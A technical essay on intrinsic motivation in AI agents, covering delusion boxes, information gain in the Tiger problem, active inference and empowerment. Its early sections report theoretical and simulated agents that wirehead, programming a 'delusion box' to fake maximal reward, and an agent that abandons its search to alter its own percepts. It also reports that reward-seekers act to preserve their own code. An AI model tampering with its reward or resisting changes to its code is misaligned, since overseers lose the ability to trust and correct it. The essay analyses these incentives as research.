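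Ring and Orseau compared four agents, each with its own utility over histories. The reward-seeker's utility is the reward in its latest observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. They calculate that if it would earn an average of r̄ per step without using the box, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5. This calculation favors ignoring the box, because it assumes that an agent that does so earns the full reward of 1 if the box doesn't exist.

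The goal-seeker gets 1 when its observations meet some condition, and the value halves with each step of delay. Suppose the goal is to see the charger's green light, and the charger is five steps away. The box can show the light in one step, so the agent uses it once the probability that there is a box exceeds 2^(1−5), or one sixteenth. The prediction-seeker gets 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, and can program the box to show something it cannot get wrong. Both agents have to hide the real world from themselves to succeed, whereas the reward-seeker can replace its reward and still see everything else.

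Aslanides put a reward-seeking agent in a similar position. The agent was searching a grid for a dispenser when a tile that would alter its percepts came within its six-step planning range. It gave up the search and went straight to the tile. After that, every percept carried the maximum reward, so the agent had no more incentive to do anything useful.

The knowledge-seeker has no comparable use for the box. If the robot programs its camera to show tails, it will see tails whether the coin is fair or two-headed, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief unchanged and it gains 0 bits. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said this agent behaves differently because an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, since it already knows what it would be putting there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility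 with this property, but said he was not certain.

Ring and Orseau argue, without claiming a proof, that an optimal knowledge-seeker, one that already knows the true environment when predicting the results of its actions, "will not consistently use" the box. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent can treat noise as information and might watch a detuned television forever, which could well be called self-delusion. A box that could draw on a source of randomness would pose the same problem. The information-seeker avoids this problem, and the 2013 paper reports that it also avoids actions leading into inescapable traps. An agent whose only goal was to predict its future perfectly might choose a trap in which every observation was the same.

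Even the information-seeking agent can be fooled by forgeries it doesn't know are possible. If a prankster shows the robot a picture of tails and it mistakes the picture for the coin, it gains a full bit by its own measure but may now be certain of something false. Its utility function rewards a change in belief, and whether that change brings it closer to the truth depends on whether its model allows for such deception.

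Forgetting is another loophole. Suppose the robot could erase its memory of the coin and toss it again. If its score is the sum of its one-step information gains, and erasing carries no penalty, it could raise its score every day by relearning the same fact. Scoring by falls in entropy closes the loophole, because erasing the memory lowers the score by exactly as much as relearning raises it. The two scores are equal on average only if the agent never forgets.

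Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, they argued, the optimal reward-seeker behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code, because the box gives it maximum reward for as long as it survives. The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, because it must stay intelligent to go on learning, but survival alone gives it no utility. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker might be the most suitable design for an artificial general intelligence.

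### What the four agents have in common

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposes a more natural way to avoid the box in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. An agent would compute its utility from its model of the environment, not directly from its observations. A robot with this utility would gain nothing by showing its camera a fake image of a full battery, because its model would still imply that the battery was empty. The approach requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models have much simpler problems. For example, he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

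His proposal weakens the case that only a desire for knowledge resists self-deception. The knowledge-seeker also relies on a good model, since it ignores a faked picture only if its model identifies the picture as fake. And a model-based utility can be about batteries or anything else in the world.

Of the four agents, the prediction-seeker is the hardest to place when dividing drives into goals and non-goals. Its objective is as intrinsic as the knowledge-seeker's, because it concerns how well the agent can predict. Yet it uses the box, as do the agents that pursue rewards and external goals. Hibbard's agent, whose objective concerns the world, leaves the box alone. So whether an agent deceives itself depends on whether it can raise its score by changing its observations while knowing that it has done so, not on whether its objective is intrinsic.

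All four of Ring and Orseau's agents satisfy the history claim, but that alone predicts very little about how they behave. If "curiosity is a goal like any other" means only that curiosity has a utility over histories, it is true of the knowledge-seeker, but it gives no reason to expect the knowledge-seeker to behave like the other three. The difference in behaviour also isn't evidence that curiosity isn't a goal, because agents with different goals behave differently too.

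Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, widen this class of agents further by extending AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists for each such function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of an endless history determines the history's value as closely as one likes. Information gain up to a fixed final step is continuous because nothing after that step affects it. Wyeth and Hutter describe Orseau's entropy-seeking agents as particularly interesting examples covered by their framework.

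Histories that stop create a difficulty. Some of the programs AIXI considers produce a few observations and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. One can treat the missing probability as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next. If it is a chance of death, the utility function has to give a value to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an actual chance of death.

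This choice can change what a knowledge-seeker does. Leike and Hutter describe an agent with two actions and two equally likely environments. The first action shows a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, but only a tenth of the time, and otherwise the interaction ends. The second action shows a 0 half the time in both environments, so it gives no information about which one the agent is in. An entropy-seeker that leaves out the probability that the interaction ends scores the informative action at 0.43 and the useless one at 0.5, so it chooses the useless one and learns nothing. If it rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the scores become 1 and 0, and it chooses the informative action.

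## Listening at two doors: information gain as a reward on beliefs

The knowledge-seeking agents' utility depends on the whole history, which grows with every step. The belief claim is stricter, because it lets each reward depend only on the agent's belief and how it changes. The Tiger problem, a standard puzzle in planning under uncertainty, is small enough that we can check the claim by hand.

A robot stands in front of two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. It can open either door, or it can listen for a growl. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, take the puzzle from a 1998 paper by Leslie Kaelbling and two colleagues. In their version, opening the safe door brings a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. Listening brings a penalty of 1, and the growl seems to come from the correct side 85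 per cent of the time.

### What a growl is worth

Let b be the probability the robot gives to the tiger being on the left. If it hears a growl from the left, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′ = 0.85b / (0.85b + 0.15(1 − b)).

The robot's belief starts at 0.5. One growl from the left raises it to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. A growl from the right cancels one from the left, so the belief depends only on the number of left growls minus the number of right growls. The table gives entropy in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

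| Lead in growls | Probability that the tiger is on the leading side | Expected payoff from opening the other door | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 0.03 |

Because the robot can't see where the tiger is, its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. We can turn it into an ordinary Markov decision process by treating the belief as the state. As Wei (2024) explains in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, the only chance left in this new process is in what the agent observes next, since Bayes' rule then fixes the next belief. The reward for action a is the average of the rewards in the possible world states:

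R(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a).

This average is linear in the belief. Opening the right-hand door is worth 110b − 100, and opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110b. If the robot has to open a door now, its best expected payoff is the higher of these two lines at each b, which forms a V with its lowest point at b = 0.5. A V is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never passes below it. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) notes that the best achievable value stays convex however many steps the agent plans ahead, because averages, sums and maxima preserve convexity.

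Convexity explains why listening helps. Before the robot listens, it expects to end up at 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability, and these average to its present belief of 0.5. On a convex curve, the average height of the two outer points is at least the height in the middle. Here it rises from −45 to −6.5, so the robot should pay up to 38.5 for a single listen. In general, a free observation o is worth

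Σ_o P(o) max_a R(b_o, a) − max_a R(b, a),

where b_o is the belief after seeing o. This is never negative. Wei traces the result to the decision theorists Ronald Howard, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and the statistician I. J. Good gave a well-known proof in 1967. The guarantee covers only the average, as judged by the agent's own beliefs, and a particular growl can still send the robot to the wrong door.

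Information can also be worth nothing. Suppose the robot has heard one growl from the left and may listen only once more before it must open a door. Another growl from the left would confirm that it should open the right-hand door. A growl from the right would leave it with no preference, so it could still open the right-hand door. Either way it has no reason to choose differently, so the second listen is worth exactly 0, even though it is certain to change the robot's belief. If the robot may listen twice more, two growls from the right could change its choice, and the pair of listens is worth about 9.8.

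Agents in Cooper and Velasquez's simulations behaved accordingly. One that looked one step ahead listened once, then opened a door, and was right 84.6 per cent of the time. One that looked six steps ahead listened 4.28 times on average and was right 99.5 per cent of the time, about what one would get by waiting until one side leads by three growls.

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a noisier copy of the first. A growl through a thick door is therefore never worth more than the same growl through a thin one. If neither signal is a noisier copy of the other, which one is better depends on the decision. Information gain ranks the two signals the same way for all decisions, so its ranking must be wrong for some of them.

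### Paying for a belief

Now suppose the tiger is stuffed and opening either door earns 10. The value is then flat at 10 across all beliefs, so hearing a growl can't raise the expected payoff. A robot that maximizes only the payoff won't give up any of it to listen.

Listening once lowers the entropy of the robot's belief from 0.69 to 0.42 nats, whichever side the growl comes from. If the robot values information gain and counts one nat as worth one unit of reward, it will still give up as much as 0.27 units of reward to listen once for a harmless stuffed tiger.

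A reward for listening that depends only on the tiger's position cannot reproduce these values. When the robot is certain where the tiger is, listening gives it no information, so the reward would have to be 0 whether the tiger is on the left or the right. The expected reward at b = 0.5 would then also be 0, but the information gain there is 0.27. A constant reward of 0.27 per listen would match the information gain at the start, but the robot would keep receiving it even after it was sure where the tiger was.

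Araya-López and colleagues handled such cases by making the reward a function ρ(b, a) of the agent's belief and action, and called the result a ρ-POMDP. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) describes an ordinary POMDP as the special case in which ρ is linear in the belief. If ρ is negative entropy or information gain, the belief claim is true by construction.

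One example from Araya-López and colleagues is the search for a hidden object. A searcher can find out where it is without seeing it, by checking every other place. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect this success. The researchers acknowledge that the state could include the whole history, but the number of states would then explode. The belief summarizes that history much more briefly while keeping everything relevant to where the object is.

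They also consider the objection that acquiring information is "always a means, not an end", so a well-defined problem should reward only what the information is for. They reply that designers sometimes separate looking for information from using it, as when a robot surveys an area before anyone knows what it will find or how to respond. The reply justifies the design, but it doesn't refute the objection as a claim about designers, whose purposes the robot need not share.

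Belief rewards can also produce behaviour that no reward on world states would. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) includes an example that rewards an agent whenever its highest probability for a visitor's location exceeds a threshold. Suppose our robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at which it is more than 90 per cent sure about the tiger. With a lead of two growls, it is 97 per cent sure. Another listen would return it to 85 per cent with probability 0.17 and could not increase its reward. The robot should therefore avoid hearing another growl, even if listening carries no penalty. By the value-of-information theorem, an agent with an ordinary reward has no reason to refuse a growl that carries no penalty and affects only its belief. Rewards on beliefs can therefore encourage an agent to learn, to stay confident, or even to stay close to complete uncertainty.

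### Curiosity as forecasting

Negative entropy can be turned back into a reward on world states if the robot has one more thing to do. Give it a slip of paper on which to write a probability q for each door, and pay it ln q(s), where s is the door that really hides the tiger. If it gave the correct door a probability of 1, it loses nothing. The less probability it gave to that door, the more it loses. With belief b, its expected payment is Σ_s b(s) ln q(s), which is highest when it writes down exactly what it believes. Therefore

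−H(b) = max over q of Σ_s b(s) ln q(s).

After one growl, an honest forecast of 85 per cent has an expected score of −0.42. Writing 50 per cent would score −0.69 and writing 99 per cent about −0.70, so the underconfident and overconfident forecasts do about equally badly. Before any growl, the best expected score is −0.69. The forecaster will therefore accept a penalty of up to 0.27 for listening, the same as the robot that values information gain. The forecaster's reward depends only on the tiger's position and the forecast it wrote.

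The forecaster also shows how information gain fits the value-of-information theorem. The second growl was worth nothing when the robot had to choose a door, because it could not change the choice. But a forecaster chooses what number to write, so any growl that changes its belief also changes its best choice. Information gain is therefore the value of information for an agent whose final decision is a forecast scored in this way.

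The expected score of each fixed forecast, plotted against the belief, is a straight line that touches the negative-entropy curve at one point and lies below it elsewhere. The curve is the upper edge of all these lines. Any continuous convex function is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, so the trick works for any such reward on beliefs. It fails for the threshold reward, which is not convex, and for rewards for uncertainty.

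*Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) approximates negative entropy with a finite set of tangents. Araya-López and colleagues had already proved that the resulting error is bounded, even though the curve becomes infinitely steep as the agent approaches certainty.

Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, worked out what happens with the simplest forecasts, where the agent names one answer and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With n possible answers, and after subtracting a constant that has no effect on the agent's choices, the expected reward falls short of negative entropy by at most

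−1 + ln(e + n − 1).

With two doors the bound is 0.31 nats. With 2,500 possible answers it is 6.82 nats, and entropy cannot exceed 7.82, so the guarantee is weak for large problems. Even with two doors, the difference can affect behaviour. A robot that earns a point for naming the correct door gains nothing from the second growl alone, although that growl reduces entropy by 0.15 nats on average. Satsangi and colleagues reduce the error by offering the agent several kinds of bet, including one that gives the same reward whether the agent is right or wrong, which amounts to abstaining. As the number of bets grows, the error can shrink towards zero.

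They tested the idea on recordings of people in a shopping mall. At each step, one neural network chose one of ten cameras, and a second network predicted which of 2,500 floor cells the person was in. The first network received a reward of 1 when the second predicted correctly. This system tracked people better than one that chose cameras at random and one rewarded for choosing a camera with the person in view. None of the networks had to calculate an explicit belief or its entropy.

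But someone has to know the right answer to score the forecast. Satsangi and colleagues assume that the true position is available during training, as it was in their labelled recordings. In the Tiger problem, an umpire would have to look behind the doors. The umpire would also have to withhold the reward until the robot had finished listening, because unless the forecast was even, the robot could work out where the tiger was from the size of the reward. A robot that rewards itself for reducing the entropy of its own belief needs neither a forecast nor an umpire.

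The two rewards can also differ when the robot's model is wrong. Suppose it thinks its hearing is 99 per cent accurate when it is really 85 per cent accurate. After one growl, it calculates a gain of 0.64 nats. But if it writes down 99 per cent, its average score is about −0.70, slightly worse than if it had written 50 per cent without listening. While planning, it makes the same choices under either reward, because it evaluates both with the same mistaken model. But if it learns from the payments it receives, the umpire's payments can correct its mistake, whereas a reward calculated from its own beliefs contains the same error.

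A forecast on paper is a fact about the world, so the world claim is true of the forecaster. It aims at something outside its own knowledge, a match between the paper and what is behind the doors, and it values knowledge only as a means to that match. The original robot's whole objective is to reduce its own uncertainty, so it values that for its own sake. Reducing curiosity to forecasting therefore preserves the robot's choices but changes one of the marks by which people identify goals. It shows that an ordinary goal can produce the same listening as curiosity, which is strong evidence against any difference in kind that is supposed to appear in behaviour. Someone who thinks the difference lies in what the agent wants for its own sake can accept the equation and keep the distinction.

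### Active inference and the weight on information

Supporters of active inference, a theory of perception and action developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, argue that curiosity needs no reward at all. On this theory, an agent chooses actions that minimise its expected free energy. With the sign reversed, so that more is better, the score for an action is

E[ln P̃(o)] + E[D_KL(new belief ‖ predicted belief)].

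The distribution P̃ assigns high probability to the observations the agent prefers. The first term, pragmatic value, favours actions that lead to those observations. The second, epistemic value, is the expected information gain.

In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) argue that active inference differs in kind from reinforcement learning. In their account, a reinforcement learner chooses according to the value of states, whereas an active-inference agent chooses according to its beliefs about states. They point out that uncertainty belongs to a belief, not to the hidden state. The tiger is definitely behind one of the doors, and only the robot is uncertain. When they removed the reward from FrozenLake, a small grid game used to test learning programs, their active-inference agent still sought information, while a standard reinforcement learner did not.

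This is a good argument against the world claim, and it is consistent with the calculation for the stuffed tiger. But it does not count against the belief claim, since a reward on beliefs also produces curiosity when every world state is worth the same. In the same experiment, a reinforcement learner that tracked its uncertainty by Bayes' rule behaved much like the active-inference agent. Sajid and colleagues say the contrast between rewards and prior preferences is "in one sense" a "false distinction", because one can read a reward as the logarithm of a preference, or the reverse. They still see a difference between maximising reward and matching a preferred distribution, since an agent that matches a distribution should visit outcomes in proportion to how much it prefers them.

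Wei writes expected free energy as a reward on beliefs, the sum of a pragmatic term that is linear in the belief and the information gain from the next observation. He proves that this sum is concave in the belief, whereas negative entropy is convex. Negative entropy is highest when the agent is certain, but the next observation then provides no information gain.

As long as the tiger stays where it is, the total gain still equals the fall in entropy from the first belief to the last, and one final forecast can replace it. This changes if the robot can press a button, without penalty, that moves the tiger behind a random door. A robot that has learned where the tiger is can then press the button, listen, and gain 0.27 nats, as often as it likes. The forecaster leaves the button alone once it has a good answer, because pressing it would spoil the forecast. Rewarding the robot for the improvement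 between a forecast before listening and one after would not help, because it could deliberately make the first forecast terrible. So wanting to know is a different objective from wanting to be finding out, and only the first reduces to ordinary forecasting when the agent can create new uncertainty.

A second difference from ordinary planning is that in standard active inference, the agent evaluates a fixed sequence of actions without allowing for the fact that it could change its plan after hearing something. A robot that plans this way sees no later benefit in listening, because it assumes it will open the same door whatever it hears. Wei argues that the epistemic term partly makes up for this, and he derives an upper limit on such an agent's lost reward that is smaller when the term is included. But his proof assumes that every action the agents take is expected to yield at least 2 nats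 of information, and a listen in the Tiger problem never yields more than 0.27. A smaller upper limit also doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

In a later version, called sophisticated inference, the agent does plan for how its beliefs will change. Ordinary planning then already counts everything that information can do for later reward, and the epistemic term is a bonus on top. This is the version that Cooper and Velasquez analyse. With listening cost c and expected information gain I(b), their recursion is

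V(listen) = −c + I(b) + E[max_a V(a, b′)],

while opening a door is worth its expected payoff. They prove that minimising expected free energy gives the same policy as solving a ρ-POMDP whose belief reward is I(b). The proof reverses the sign of the free-energy recursion, turns its minimum into a maximum, and shows by induction that the two recursions agree at every step. In this setting, then, the active-inference agent simply is a planner with a bonus for information gain.

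The main proof assumes that the hidden state stays fixed, the agent makes one final choice after observing, and it plans over a limited number of steps without discounting. Cooper and Velasquez extend it to problems where the agent moves between observations, such as inspecting a structure for faults, as long as neither moving nor observing changes what the agent is trying to learn. The extension doesn't cover biopsies and other tests that alter what they measure. Cooper and Velasquez also say that their approach inherits convexity from ρ-POMDPs, but this conflicts with Wei's proof that the information gain for each step is concave.

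Cooper and Velasquez's larger claim is that active inference fixes the weight of the bonus at exactly 1 when information is measured in nats, so nobody needs to tune it. But a weight of 1 means one unit of reward per nat, so the theory fixes the weight only after the designer has chosen the size of a unit of reward. Wei shows that multiplying the reward by λ is equivalent to multiplying the weight on information by 1/λ. Suppose we divide every payoff in the Tiger problem by 100. A robot that maximises reward alone still waits for a lead of three growls, because all its comparisons come out the same. The robot with the bonus now waits for a lead of four, according to the recursion above.

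In simulations of the original Tiger problem, the bonus made almost no difference. The agent listened 4.22 times on average and succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, the same success rate as the ordinary planner. An agent that valued only information, minus the penalty for listening, never listened at all, as expected when each listen subtracts 1 and the information from a growl adds at most 0.27. The bonus helped more on a task with four possible illnesses and two imperfect tests. The agent with the bonus was right 97.1 per cent of the time, against 89.2 per cent for a planner that looked equally far ahead, and it also earned more reward. On an eight-by-eight grid with a target hidden in one square, the agent with the bonus succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time and the planner 2.5 per cent.

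Both planners could look only two or three steps ahead in these harder tasks. On the large grid, one noisy scan narrows down the 64 squares so little that a planner with a short horizon may assign no value to scanning. The bonus rewards even the first scan. These results support using information gain as a substitute for foresight, and when it is used that way, its value to the designer is instrumental.

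When the penalty for a wrong answer is small, the bonus leads the agent to explore too much. In a simpler two-state test, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and each observation lost 0.1 and was 75 per cent accurate. The ordinary planner made 3.22 observations on average, was right 90.5 per cent of the time and earned 0.49. The agent with the bonus made 5.55 observations and was right 97.1 per cent of the time, but earned only 0.39 because it kept observing after the gain in accuracy no longer made up for the penalty. Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 random two-state problems. A weight of 1 came close to the best achievable reward in 9 per cent of them when the agent looked one step ahead and in 32 per cent when it looked three steps ahead, so even then a different weight would have earned noticeably more in about two thirds of the problems.

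## The robot in a corridor: empowerment as a reward computed from the dynamics

The curious robot needed a reward that depends on its beliefs. If a robot knows its building well and wants empowerment, its reward can be simpler, a number for each place where it might stand. The numbers come from the dynamics, which are the probabilities p(s′ | a, s) of ending up in state s′ after action a in state s. The empowerment of a state is

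E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here A is the action, S′ is the next state, and p(a) gives each available action a probability. The mutual information I(A; S′ | s) is the average amount of information the action gives about the next state. Its maximum is called the channel capacity, a term from the theory of telephone and telegraph lines, where the action corresponds to the message sent and the next state to the message received. For n-step empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions chosen in advance, and S′ is the state after the last one.

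If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. An action adds nothing to empowerment if it leads to the same state as another.

### Five cells

Suppose the robot is in a corridor of five cells and can move left, move right or stay. If it drives into an end of the corridor, it stays in place. From an inner cell it can reach three cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. From either end it can reach only two, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The table also shows the values after someone builds a wall between cells 3 and 4.

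| Empowerment (bits) | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no wall | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Two steps, no wall | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.58 |
| One step, with wall | 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps, with wall | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 |

Cell 1 shows why the formula needs a maximum. Moving left and staying both leave the robot in cell 1, so if it chooses its three actions equally often, it ends up there two thirds of the time and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. If it moves right half the time instead, the mutual information rises to 1 bit. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) show in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the best action distribution in a deterministic world makes every reachable state equally likely.

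The robot doesn't have to act this way. If it seeks two-step empowerment, it will go to cell 3 and stay there. Its actions are then completely predictable and carry no information, so a formula based on the actions it will take would give cell 3 a score of 0. Empowerment is instead a maximum over the actions the robot could take. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the influence of a person who shares an environment with a robot. It describes the maximising distribution as a way to score the state, not as a prediction of what the person will do.

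The history claim requires a utility that doesn't change with the agent's policy. Empowerment meets this requirement, even though it depends on actions the robot never takes. The robot could reach the same cells from cell 3 whether it usually stands there or never goes there. As Belikov notes, empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the set of actions, not on the policy.

### A table and a rule for writing tables

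Each row above is an ordinary reward function. Mohamed and Rezende suggest using empowerment this way, as a state-dependent reward that any standard planning algorithm can maximise. A designer could copy the second row into a robot whose program has nothing to do with control, which would then earn 2.32 for each minute in cell 3 and less elsewhere. That robot and the empowerment robot would behave identically in this corridor. So the world claim is true of empowerment when the dynamics are fixed, although it was false of information gain.

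In *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018) built both drives and found a similar contrast. Their curiosity reward kept changing because the models behind it were still learning. Their empowerment reward stayed the same throughout training because they calculated it from dynamics they assumed were known.

Suppose someone builds the wall overnight without changing either robot's program. The robot that calculates two-step empowerment now scores cell 3 at 1.58 bits, the same as cells 1 and 2, so it no longer favors cell 3. The robot with the copied table still goes there because its table still lists cell 3 at 2.32 bits.

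A reward function assigns numbers to states. Empowerment is a rule that produces a reward function from any environment, once someone has specified what the agent can do and sense there. This is the strongest reason to think empowerment differs from an ordinary goal.

The rule "one point for every minute charged" also works in any building, but unlike empowerment, it depends only on the battery. A wall between the robot and its charger makes the points harder to earn without changing how many points each minute of charging is worth. In reinforcement learning terms, the wall changes the value of the robot's position, meaning the total reward it can expect from there, but not the reward. Mohamed and Rezende compare empowerment to a value function because it also scores a state by what could follow from it. Planners normally calculate values from a reward, whereas an empowerment-seeking agent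 uses this value-like quantity as its reward.

### Putting the wall in the state

One reply is that the state should include the walls, since they are part of the world. The corridor has four places for a wall, which makes 16 possible arrangements and 80 combinations of arrangement and cell, so a table with 80 entries covers every case. Building a wall then moves the robot to a different entry without changing the table.

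Salge and colleagues accept this point. Their formalism treats moving through the world and altering it both as changes of state, which is also the natural way to describe a robot that can build walls. In one of Mohamed and Rezende's simulations, an agent could pick up a key that opened a door. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent had it, and then highest near the door. One table can represent both cases if the state records whether the agent has the key.

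But the larger table only covers changes that the designer thought to include. Suppose the floor of cell 3 becomes slippery, so that half of all attempts to leave it fail. One-step empowerment there falls from 1.58 to 0.58 bits, and the cell goes from joint best to worst in the corridor. If instead the robot's motor breaks and it can no longer move left, it has 1 bit of empowerment everywhere except cell 5, where it has none.

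Other simulations show the same dependence on physics and on the agent's body. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), agents on a ring-shaped track had more empowerment when they had skills that reduced slipping. Mohamed and Rezende found that a fixed box lowered empowerment around it, while a box the agent could push raised it.

A defender of the reply can also add the floor's friction and the motor's condition to the state. If they keep adding such facts, the state eventually contains the complete dynamics, and the reward is a fixed function of the cell and the dynamics. But that function is just the rule for producing reward tables. The world claim also becomes empty if "the world" includes everything the agent could do, for the same reason it became empty when the robot's memory chip counted as part of the world.

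A wrong model distorts an agent's reward as well as its plans. If the robot hasn't noticed the new wall, it will still calculate 2.32 bits for cell 3. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent may take an unexplored area to be noisy because it cannot yet predict what happens there. It will then avoid the area, even if learning about it would increase its empowerment in the long run.

Suppose the robot knows it might be wrong and gives the wall a probability of one half. From cell 3, its one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits without the wall and 1 bit with it, an average of 1.29. But if the robot first averages its predictions, so that moving right seems to work half the time, its empowerment is only 1.17 bits. The difference of 0.12 bits is the empowerment the robot would gain, on average, by finding out whether the wall is there.

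The average, 1.29, is the expected value of a reward that depends on the cell and the wall, so the world claim holds for it. The other figure, 1.17, is the value of a convex function of the robot's belief, so only the belief claim holds for it, and maximising it makes the robot slightly curious. "Maximise empowerment" could mean maximising either quantity. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) calculates empowerment separately for each combination of state and belief.

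### Staircases, tunnels and bridges

Salge and colleagues wanted to know what an agent would build if empowerment were its only motive. They put it in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft, where it could move, pick up an adjacent block, carry one block at a time, and place or destroy it. Before each action, the agent used an exact model of the world to estimate how many positions it could reach in 15 steps from each state it might enter next. It made each estimate by simulating 1,000 random action sequences, then chose the action leading to the state with the highest estimate.

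The first experiment placed agents with three kinds of body in a world of 3 × 3 × 8 blocks, with earth in the lowest five layers. After 1,000 turns, an agent that could climb one block at a time had usually dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases. A flying agent had cleared a shaft through the middle and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually left the ground as it was, because it would not be able to get out if it dug down.

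This last agent's empowerment still counted the positions it could reach by digging. The agent kept these options but never used them, because using them would have destroyed most of its other options. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return.

All three agents used the same program to choose actions, but they would need three different reward tables, each enormous. Each of the 72 positions is either empty or full of earth, which gives about 4.7 × 10²¹ arrangements before counting the agent's position. The world claim is true in principle for each body, but nobody would write those tables down, and none would work for another body. Salge and colleagues checked this by estimating how much empowerment each kind of agent would have in a world built by another. The climbing and flying agents each had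 more in their own.

In a second world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. Touching lava killed the agent, but dying carried no penalty. The agent typically took a block of earth from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It avoided the lava because a dead agent's moves have no effect, which leaves it with one reachable position and an empowerment of log 1, or 0. Each step was the one that gave the agent the most options, though to an observer it might seem to have the goal of getting across.

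In the third world, the lava spread. The agent survived in all of the trials, about 50 in total, by building an island, digging tunnels or damming the flow. Salge and colleagues concede that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept it alive, but a designer would have had to add separate rewards for bridges and tunnels.

Empowerment can also keep an agent in one place. Belikov gives the example of a switch with many settings. A dial with 100 settings at the end of our corridor would give the robot more than 6.6 bits from a single turn, so it might never leave. He suggests adding an energy level to the state and making the agent's movements less reliable when its energy is low. Low energy then reduces empowerment, which gives the robot a reason to visit the charger even though nobody rewards it for charging.

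### Guessing the action from its result

Calculating a channel capacity exactly takes a lot of computation. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, goes through every sequence of actions, and with five actions there are already 3,125 sequences of length five. Mohamed and Rezende developed an approximation that a neural network can learn from experience. It starts from mutual information as a fall in uncertainty, in this case uncertainty about the action once the result is known:

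I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

A network called a decoder looks at the states before and after and gives a probability q(a | s′, s) to each action that could have led from one to the other. Replacing the true probabilities with the decoder's guesses gives a number that is never higher than the mutual information, and equals it when the guesses are perfect. Methods of this kind are called variational. Belikov writes the corresponding reward for a single step as

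r = log q(a | s′, s) − log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent chose the action. The agent earns more when the result gives away what it did and when the action was hard to predict beforehand.

In cell 3, a robot that chooses its three actions with equal probability earns 1.58 bits per action, because its new position always reveals the action. In cell 1, moving right also earns 1.58 bits, but moving left and staying earn only 0.58 bits each, because the decoder cannot distinguish them. The average is 0.92 bits, as before. If the robot moves right half the time, every action earns exactly 1 bit, which is the capacity.

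There are two ways to use the decoder. Mohamed and Rezende use it to estimate E(s), and a separate policy then seeks states with high estimates. Once training has finished, the estimate is still a reward on states. An agent can instead maximise r directly. Its reward then contains its own policy, and in cell 3 it does best by moving at random. No fixed reward on states could make random movement strictly better than every predictable choice.

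The approximation worked well in small worlds. In environments with at most 400 states, Mohamed and Rezende found that approximate and exact empowerment peaked in the same places, such as the centre of a room or near its doors. In a simulation with two rooms, the two values were almost perfectly correlated. Larger worlds are harder. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, Keller and colleagues found that many methods from the family that includes empowerment did no better than random exploration when the agent learned from images. They suspect that the variational estimates of mutual information are the cause.

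### Goal-reaching with a fixed decoder

*Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows that a small change to the decoder turns this method into ordinary training to reach goals. An agent receives a code z at the start of a run and chooses actions that depend on it. Its reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. The reward is high when the decoder can identify the code from the agent's state. In skill discovery, which often uses this objective, the codes have no meaning at first and the agent develops a different behaviour for each.

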